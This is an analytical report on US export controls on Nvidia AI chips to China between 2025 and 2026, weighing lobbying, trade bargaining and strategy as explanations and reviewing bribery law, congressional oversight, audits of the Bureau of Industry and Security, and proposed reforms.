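Huawei does not publish its production limits, but it evidently cannot keep up with demand. In the autumn of 2026 Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said that its Ascend AI chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. He also admitted that Huawei lacked the capacity to supply even its home market, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The company raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), blaming a shortage of components. Inc. Russia, citing Reuters, says the scarce component is high-speed memory. US export controls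 make that memory harder for Huawei to buy, so they probably contribute to the shortage.

This weakens the case for H200 sales. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. Imports could still hurt Huawei by bringing down its prices, or by keeping programmers on CUDA until its factories catch up.

Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia for training, the stage at which a model learns from data, and use domestic chips mainly for inference. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. But DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia and has released software to make Huawei's chips easier to use. Huawei's chip-design arm says that Nvidia's CUDA software matters much less to leading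 laboratories than it did two years ago. It has an obvious interest in saying so, though DeepSeek's plans suggest that dependence on CUDA is declining.

Opponents rejected this reasoning. In the week that BIS issued the H200 rule, Matt Pottinger of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "myths" were leading policymakers towards "a losing path".

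### Beijing's limits on buying

The dependence strategy could work only if Chinese companies bought the chips, and Beijing had been discouraging them from buying since 2025. When reporters asked Huang on 3 December 2025 whether China would accept the H200, he said, "We have no clue," according to Taipei Times (2025). Trump approved the sales five days later.

Early in 2026, Beijing told its technology companies to pause their H200 orders, while the State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a security review of the supply chain. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials feared a flood of American processors would hold back Chinese chipmakers, and raised cybersecurity concerns. Beijing thus appears to have expected the effect Lutnick hoped for, and acted to prevent it.

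A shortage of computing power made Beijing relent a little in July. Companies could apply to buy H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to a Financial Times report that Goel summarises in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Their combined total was about 3% of the H200s Washington had approved. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had to clear every purchase and steered buyers towards using most of their chips in Hong Kong.

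Hong Kong could not run all of the about 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was holding, mainly for Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware calculated that servers for these chips would draw roughly 625 megawatts, more than the 581 megawatts of all the city's existing data centres.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the following months may include chips that never reached the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Nvidia did not explain why it stopped shipping them that month.

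Beijing therefore let in some chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and kept much of the remaining market for its own industry. That is close to the worst outcome for a policy meant to slow Huawei. Supporters can fairly reply that Trump did not know this would happen in December 2025, but Beijing's reaction to the H20 had given him some warning.

### Rare earths and the tariff truce

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments suspended their measures under a truce at the end of that month, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025)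 documents the US suspension. Washington was willing to trade an export control for Chinese concessions, so lobbying by chip companies isn't needed to explain that decision.

The same motive could also explain the H20's return in July 2025, which Lutnick and Bessent linked to the trade talks. Fortune judged that Chinese pressure had probably played a role. Officials told The Wire China that export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations at the Commerce Department.

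Bargaining with China explains the H200 decision less well. Trump approved the chip more than five weeks after he and Xi Jinping had settled the truce at their meeting, and Beijing then stopped its companies from buying it, which made it a poor concession to bargain with. Trump may still have meant the approval as a gesture to keep the truce alive. That would have made sense because China had not fully resumed its rare-earth exports. In November 2026, its exports to the United States were still about 75% below their earlier level, according to an estimate by the think tank CSIS in HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*.

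Trade explains the slow enforcement better. According to Caputo and Curi, Lutnick held back action against Megaspeed because he feared a trade war. On 16 November 2026 Trump publicly defended Lutnick, saying that he had not wanted to damage relations with China, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. The trade explanation is therefore supported by a statement from the president, which the allegation of favouritism lacks. However, Trump was defending a member of his own cabinet, and fear of a trade war would not rule out a wish to help Nvidia as well.

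### Revenue, and dislike of the earlier rules

Trump openly asked for a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales, so revenue was clearly one of his aims. According to Cameron, Huang testified that the president saw the H200 sales as an "opportunity for the United States". Revenue explains the decision to allow H20 sales less well, because Trump demanded a share only after the government had promised the licences, and it does not explain why he refused to allow Blackwell sales.

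The 25% charge also fits poorly with the plan to hold back Huawei. A government trying to flood a market with chips wants them to be cheap. Nvidia's profit margins are large enough to absorb the charge, but paying it leaves the company less room to cut prices.

The Trump administration's dislike of rules inherited from Biden best explains why it withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025. BIS criticized the rule as a burden on innovation. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) quotes Huang praising the withdrawal as "a great reversal of a wrong policy", but Trump's officials did not need his urging to oppose a Biden rule.

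That explanation does not fit the H20 decision, because the Trump administration lifted a restriction it had imposed itself. The administration also kept at least one Biden rule. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied after the diffusion rule ended. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023.

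Some officials told The Wire China they thought the loss of expert staff had left policy on Chinese technology at the whim of the president. That would explain the reversals, and it would also make a phone call from Huang more valuable.

### The refusal to sell Blackwell chips

Several important decisions went against the companies. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 despite Huang's lobbying, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on rented chips and on sales to South-east Asia. Its refusal to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China is the most revealing, because Huang seems to have come close to winning.

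Trump planned to raise Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips to China when he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told him that the sales would strengthen China's data centres and threaten national security. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick also opposed the idea, according to the Journal's text on the digital newsstand Magzter.

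Trump dropped the subject in the face of almost united opposition. After the meeting on 30 October, he said that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). About a week later, the White House reportedly told federal agencies that it would not license a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newest chips for China either (investingLive, 2025).

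This counts against the idea that money was enough. Nvidia had pledged $25 million for the White House ballroom that month, and had already promised up to $500 billion of American production and 15% of its H20 sales. It also complicates the view that Lutnick protected Nvidia, since he opposed the sale the company wanted most. The United States got its rare-earth magnets anyway, in return for other concessions.

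On the other hand, it took most of Trump's senior advisers to stop Huang. Five weeks later, when they were less united, he got permission to sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20.

Trump's remarks suggest a policy of selling China only older chips. He said in November 2026 that Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA. Such a policy would explain the H20, H200 and Blackwell decisions without any influence from Huang, who wanted to offer China the most competitive chips he could. But it would not explain the April 2025 ban on the H20, which was already the weakest of the three.

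Neither lobbying nor trade easily explains the November 2026 tightening. It came three days before Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen, and the trade truce was due to expire in January. Trump did postpone some tougher limits, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." The rule also exempted companies headquartered in the United States from the new licence requirement for five countries. That exemption benefits the big American cloud companies, but Washington can also police them more easily than foreign ones.

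### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | What companies sought | What they gave or pledged | What else changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Continued sales to China | Nvidia's pledge of up to $500 billion of US production, five days after the notice | DeepSeek's success alarmed officials | Nvidia lost |
| End of diffusion rule, May 2025 | Withdrawal of the rule | Nvidia's pledge; Gulf investment pledges | Allies objected; Trump visited the Gulf | Companies won |
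| H20's return, July 2025 | Licences for China | Nvidia's pledge; a 15% share only afterwards | Trade tensions eased | Nvidia and AMD won |
| Blackwell for China, October–November 2025 | Permission to sell | 15% of H20 sales; $25 million ballroom pledge | Rare-earth truce; advisers united against the sale | Nvidia lost |
| Chips for the Gulf, November 2025–July 2026 | Large, regular supplies | Matching data centres from the UAE; Saudi pledges | Closer military ties | Licences for both; licence-free access for approved buyers in the UAE |
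| H200 for China, December 2025 | Permission to sell | 25% of sales; the ballroom pledge | Huawei advanced; the truce held | Nvidia won, but Beijing limited purchases |
| H200 licence terms, early 2026 | Looser customer checks | No new offer known | Trump wanted speed | Final terms secret |
| Action on Megaspeed, 2025–26 | Megaspeed denied wrongdoing; Nvidia contacted investigators | No offer known | Trade truce; Huang's resignation | Long delay, then blacklisting |
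| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Nvidia wanted more sales to smaller Asian cloud companies | No new offer known | Huang's resignation; cabinet dispute | Tighter rules, with exemptions for US companies |

The amount companies gave is a poor predictor of whether they won. Nvidia had given more by October 2025, when it lost on Blackwell, than by July, when it won on the H20. The Gulf is the exception, because the UAE's matching commitment was directly linked to what it received. Access and persuasion explain the decisions better than gifts do, though the losses still need explaining.

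The case for influence is strongest for the H20's return. Trump said that Huang had asked for it, the reversal came days after they met, and the security reasons for the ban still applied. The trade talks are a serious alternative explanation. The plan to hold back Huawei is a weaker one, because Huawei could not yet fill the gap left by the ban.

Influence also explains Nvidia's part in the H200 licence terms better than strategy does. Making Chinese developers dependent on American chips requires many of them to use the chips, but a rule that the seller must report who they are would do little to prevent that. Looser checks would mainly have made the sales easier. It is still unknown whether Nvidia got looser checks.

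National security explains the April restriction and the Blackwell refusal much better than influence does. It also explains the content of the November 2026 rule, although the scandal around Huang probably affected its timing. For Megaspeed, trade and influence would both lead to a delay, and the public evidence does not clearly favour either explanation.

For the H200, the strategic explanation cannot be separated from the lobbying one. In 2025, while the H20 ban was still in force, Huang said that Huawei's newest chip rivalled the H200, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang applauds US trade moves*. By December, Huawei's comparable performance was the reported reason for letting Nvidia sell the H200. Officials could have reached this view from their own intelligence, or taken it from Huang or from David Sacks, the White House adviser who agreed with him. If Huang persuaded Trump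 with a strategic argument, Trump acted on both strategy and Nvidia's lobbying.

Government files could show where the argument came from. An official estimate of Huawei's output that predated Huang's lobbying would support the strategic account, while a briefing that relied on Nvidia's figures would support the lobbying account. Officials' response to new facts is also evidence. By November 2026 they knew that Huawei was short of chips and that Beijing was limiting purchases, which gave anyone trying to create Chinese dependence on US chips good reason to reconsider licensing H200s for China. The policy was still in place, but it was less than a year old and sales had only just picked up.

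## What limits corporate influence on export decisions?

Congress limits corporate influence more than the courts or ethics law do. Bribery prosecutors must prove that something of value was exchanged for an official act, conflict-of-interest law exempts the president, and few people can sue over an export licence. Most of the sworn testimony and licence records now public came from congressional committees, which Democrats will control from January 2027. Auditors have found gaps in how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks exports, but have not yet reported on Nvidia's influence.

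### Bribery law

Section 201 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to corruptly give a federal official anything of value in return for an official act, or for an official to demand it. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "official act" in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Virginia governor Bob McDonnell and his wife had accepted about $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement, and McDonnell had arranged meetings and hosted an event for him. The court unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction, ruling that an official act must be a decision or action on a specific government matter, or pressure on another official to take one. Arranging a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not enough by itself.

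Granting an export licence is clearly an official act under *McDonnell*, and so would be a president's order to grant one, but giving someone access is not. If a company paid for a seat at a dinner and received only a chance to talk to the president, that would not be a bribe, even if the conversation later changed a decision. Jensen Huang's known influence on Trump came mostly through conversations.

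In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a law covering state and local officials bans bribes but not gratuities, meaning rewards that nobody agreed on beforehand. Prosecutors had used the law against James Snyder, who was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought about $1.1 million of garbage trucks from a local company. The company later paid him $13,000, which he called a consulting fee.

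After *Snyder*, it is still illegal to thank a Commerce Department official with cash, because section 201 separately bans gratuities to federal officials. But that ban covers only what an official receives "personally" for a particular act, and Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom went to the Trust for the National Mall. The bribery offence is broader and includes benefits that an official demands for "any other person or entity". Prosecutors could in principle apply it to the ballroom gift, but they would have to prove that someone sought or gave the money in return for a decision. The public evidence is the White House's request and the timing, and Huang has denied any connection.

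An investment pledge is even harder to treat as a bribe, because the company owns the factory it builds and the official gets only political credit. Governments also openly offer companies better treatment for investing, as the Trump administration does with chip tariffs, so a prosecutor would have to explain why the same bargain is a crime when it concerns an export licence.

A case against the president would face further obstacles. Justice Department policy rules out indicting a sitting president, and *Trump v. United States* (2024) gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts. Under the majority opinion, prosecutors in a bribery case can still use evidence of what a president demanded or received, but not testimony or private records from the president's advisers that probe the official act itself. In a case about the H200, that could exclude testimony from advisers who heard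 Trump explain his decision.

The Justice Department also decides whether to investigate. On 30 November 2026, one of its officials said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Mollman reported.

### Conflicts of interest and gifts

Section 208 of title 18 bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. An official with more than a small holding of Nvidia shares has to stay out of decisions on the company's licences, sell the shares or get a waiver. The law applies to the appointees who reported owning millions of dollars of Nvidia shares.

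Congress exempted the president and vice-president from the conflict-of-interest law. The Justice Department had argued in 1974 that applying the law to a president could interfere with his constitutional duties, since nobody else can perform them. That is a good reason not to make a president withdraw from decisions, but a weaker reason not to make him sell his shares.

Section 208 also does not cover the financial interests of an official's adult children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's sons run Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm he used to run. House Democrats say that the firm held about $310 million of Nvidia shares at the end of March 2026, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* A financial firm may hold shares for trading or on behalf of clients, so the figure does not prove that the firm was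 betting on export decisions. Separate ethics regulations tell officials to consider stepping aside when a relative's interests would make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality, but the department can authorise them to take part anyway.

Federal employees generally cannot accept gifts from companies that want something from their agency. The president can, unless he uses his office to solicit the gift or accepts it in return for being influenced. Agencies can accept donations when Congress has authorised it, as it has for the National Park Service, which looks after the White House grounds. The Park Service is part of the Interior Department, whose policy is to check donors for conflicts with its own business, but the Commerce Department handled Nvidia's export licences.

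Ethics rules do little to limit friendly relations between a regulator and a company. Anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs* said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was interested in having Huang speak at the bureau's annual conference in January 2027. They said executives of companies BIS regulates rarely headline the event. BIS said it had not yet invited any speakers.

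### Who can sue?

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. People who object to an export licence seldom have such an injury. The export control law also rules out the usual claim that an agency acted unreasonably, though constitutional claims remain possible.

A company that pays the government a share of its sales would have standing to challenge the charge in court. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), an exporter challenged a federal harbour tax of 0.125% of its cargo's value. The Supreme Court unanimously found the tax unconstitutional for exports because a charge based on a cargo's value did not reflect the cost of the services the exporter used. A 15% or 25% charge on chips looks much harder to justify by that standard. The government would reply that its H200 charge is a tariff on imports.

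No chip company appears to have tested the argument in court. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest claims, but they depend on the government for licences. Some of the strongest critics are in Congress. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the top Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, called the H200 charge "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system" in a November 2026 letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). But individual members usually cannot sue over a loss of Congress's power (*Raines v. Byrd*, 1997), and taxpayers generally cannot sue just because they dislike how the government raises money.

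Competitors may have more success suing over payments to the president's businesses. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York let hotel and restaurant owners sue Trump over foreign governments' spending at his properties, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling as moot in 2021, after he left office. A shareholder of Circle, a stablecoin company that competes with World Liberty Financial, filed the October 2026 lawsuit over Emirati money in World Liberty. He did so without Circle's approval, so he must first show that he may sue on the company's behalf.

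### What Congress can do

Congressional committees can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and demand documents. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren also used her right under the Export Control Reform Act, as a committee's senior minority member, to demand information, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

Warren wanted information about a loophole that BIS had created by accident. In January 2025, BIS told chip factories such as TSMC to presume that the advanced chips they exported needed a licence unless they had checked the customer. That rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI diffusion rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, factories could again make chips for unvetted intermediaries. BIS closed the loophole in November, four months after Warren's letter.

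Warren had sent BIS a second letter on 29 July, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked whether Kessler was reviewing applications personally and whether the two committees that settle disputes between departments still met regularly. If they have stopped meeting, the departments of Defense, State and Energy have lost their normal way of challenging a licence that Commerce wants to grant. According to the letter, BIS had last added to its trade blacklist on 9 October 2025, which suggests a gap of about 13 months before it blacklisted Megaspeed, rather than the 18 months CBS News reported.

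In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, also asked Lutnick for the analysis behind the H200 decision, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Moolenaar challenged the claim that Huawei had caught up. He said its recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip, made only in Chinese factories, would probably be a step backwards. He wanted a briefing by mid-January, but BIS could publish its H200 rule that month without his approval.

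The scandal around Huang gave these requests much more force. Within three weeks of his resignation on 12 November 2026, Republican chairmen had released licence files, and Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified under oath. House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) presented the release as a use of the chairman's powers under ECRA. No chairman had used those powers on that scale before, so the main obstacle had been political will.

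Getting Lutnick to appear also took some pressure. He agreed to testify and then withdrew, which Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called "troubling and potentially telling". Scott said he was prepared to compel him, according to The Straits Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee*. The White House denied a report that it had told Lutnick to stay away, and said on 1 December that he would appear at the hearing, which is set for 17 December. He will face questions about the delay in acting against Megaspeed, which he has so far answered mainly through spokesmen and on social media. His answers at the hearing will carry more weight because lying to Congress is a crime.

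Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and Gregory Meeks is likely to become chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In November, Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked the Commerce Department for its records of contacts with Nvidia about Megaspeed, according to NDTV Profit's *House Democrats Seek Records On Nvidia Sway Over Megaspeed Probe*. They could not compel the department to comply, but as chairman Meeks would be able to issue subpoenas.

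Enforcing a subpoena against the administration can take years. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Congress can hold an official in contempt, but it relies on the Justice Department to prosecute. Subpoenas against Nvidia and Cantor Fitzgerald are easier to enforce, because companies cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice secret.

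Some evidence may be gone, since Huang says he routinely deletes his messages. Wyden and Neal told Lutnick to preserve his department's records and reminded him that destroying them to obstruct an investigation can lead to a prison sentence. Federal law also requires officials to preserve messages about government business, including those on personal accounts. If Lutnick followed that law, the department should have his side of any exchange with Huang.

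Congress also controls BIS's budget. Since 1992, Congress has barred the federal firearms bureau from spending money on applications from people who want their gun rights restored, which stopped the process without repealing the law that allows it. A similar ban on processing H200 licences for China would stop those sales, because exporters cannot ship without a licence. But in 2025 the Justice Department avoided the firearms ban by taking responsibility for the applications away from the bureau. An administration could try the same with export licences unless Congress wrote the ban to cover every department.

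The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can also decide whether an agency should have submitted a policy to Congress. In May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, it found that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the diffusion rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can overturn them by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The president can veto that resolution, so the GAO's decision made it harder to change policy by press release but did not force BIS to enforce the diffusion rule.

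### What auditors have checked

GAO found in June 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled since 2013, but that positions in its licensing branch had only gone from 217 to 218. BIS had not produced a long-term staffing plan since 2016. Officials from other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS said it had removed only conditions that were redundant or clashed with its standard terms, and accepted GAO's recommendations.

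The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. It found that none broke the regulations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the sample was random, the true share of improper approvals was probably below about 4%, so nearly 700 licences could still have been improper. This kind of review also cannot detect influence on the rules themselves, because a licence for Tencent could follow the January 2026 rule even if Nvidia had helped to write that rule.

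The inspector general found worse problems with checks made after export. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the visits BIS makes to confirm that buyers in China and Hong Kong are using goods as promised. From 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million shipments for these visits, or about one in 14,600. Twenty-three of the visits never took place, and another 76 cases stayed open past their deadlines. In 13 of those, the check had not cleared the buyer, but BIS did not put the buyer on a watch list until the auditors asked. BIS accepted the audit's two recommendations.

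An audit of controls on Russia and Belarus by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) also found weaknesses in how BIS chose which shipments to check. Together the audits suggest that BIS's supervision was already poor under both Biden and Trump, so a lapse in an Nvidia case does not by itself prove that Nvidia caused it.

BIS's record is stronger on penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The chip-design software maker Cadence alone accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that year.

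Two reviews could provide more information about AI chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) includes a study of whether BIS adequately oversees advanced computing exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The office has also announced an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips. On 2 December Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked the office to extend that evaluation to conflicts of interest. Her questions, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026), include whether Lutnick told Kessler to intervene in the Megaspeed case for Nvidia, and whether Lutnick gave Cantor Fitzgerald non-public information. By late November, none of the congressional inquiries had established that either happened.

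The inspector general can question Commerce Department staff and subpoena documents from companies, but can't compel outsiders to testify. The post also has no permanent holder. Duane Townsend, a senior official, is performing its duties and may find it harder to investigate a cabinet secretary than a confirmed inspector general would.

### Reforms

Some of these ideas are in bills before Congress, and others are practices that the government already follows elsewhere.

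| Reform | What it would address | Cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of company contacts about licences | Unrecorded calls and meetings | Staff time; less candid applicants | Applicants and some officials |
| Routine publication of approvals | Secrecy about who gets chips | Rivals learn customers and volumes | Exporters |
| Congressional review of large sales | Quick approvals after private appeals | About 30 days a sale | Nvidia, AMD and the White House |
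| Ban on gifts from applicants | Donations such as the one for the ballroom | No delay | Donors and the White House |
| Legal deadlines for decisions | Delay as a source of pressure | Less time for security checks | Officials who want longer reviews |

The Federal Communications Commission already has a system for logging contacts. Anyone who lobbies it privately on most open matters must file a summary of the conversation, normally within two business days, and the commission publishes it. BIS could give its log to the congressional committees first and publish it after a delay, to protect commercial secrets. Such a log would have recorded Teter's reported calls to Kessler, but not Huang's calls to Trump unless it also covered the White House, where the most important conversations seem to have taken place. A president would probably resist including the White House, and could argue that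 Congress has no right to regulate who advises him.

Congress made a small start on disclosure with a law, signed by Trump in August 2025, that requires BIS to send two committees an annual report on licence applications. The report covers only buyers that are in countries under a US arms embargo and on BIS's blacklist or its list of military end users (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, but their H200 licences need not appear in the report unless BIS has listed them too.

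Even this limited disclosure worries exporters. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily that a company could sue over a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered. Publishing approvals after six months or a year would reduce the commercial harm. The usual worry that disclosure would show Beijing which Chinese companies are buying matters less for the H200, because the Chinese government clears those purchases itself.

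The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress advance notice of some chip sales, much as it already receives notice of large arms sales. The arms sale precedent suggests notice would matter more than the power to block. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Trump vetoed all of them. But an administration that has to notify Congress must explain a sale before it happens, while lawmakers can still object in public. The notice period would delay a sale by about a month, which is significant when BIS already takes an average of 62 days, but small for a sale of tens of thousands of chips.

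A ban on gifts from licence applicants would resemble the existing ban on campaign contributions by federal contractors, which a federal appeals court unanimously upheld in 2015. In November 2025 Warren proposed the narrower Stop Ballroom Bribery Act, which would restrict ballroom donations from people with conflicts of interest. A ban on applicants' gifts should also stop officials from asking for them, since Nvidia donated after the White House approached it. The ban would not cover investment pledges, which are not gifts, or the revenue share, which the government demanded.

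Deadlines could stop officials from delaying a licence to extract concessions from a company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8289* (2026), which Meeks introduced with the Republican Darrell Issa, aims to speed up licensing. According to Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, the bill would require decisions within 90 days, an explanation to the applicant after 120 days, quarterly public figures on licences and a GAO audit.

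BIS's regulations already set a 90-day limit, but it has not prevented long waits. Early in 2025 officials told licensing staff to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted for months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A deadline in law would help only if missing it had consequences. Automatic approval would be dangerous because an understaffed bureau could license a sale without reviewing it. Automatically referring late applications to the other departments' secretaries would put pressure on BIS without granting the licence by default.
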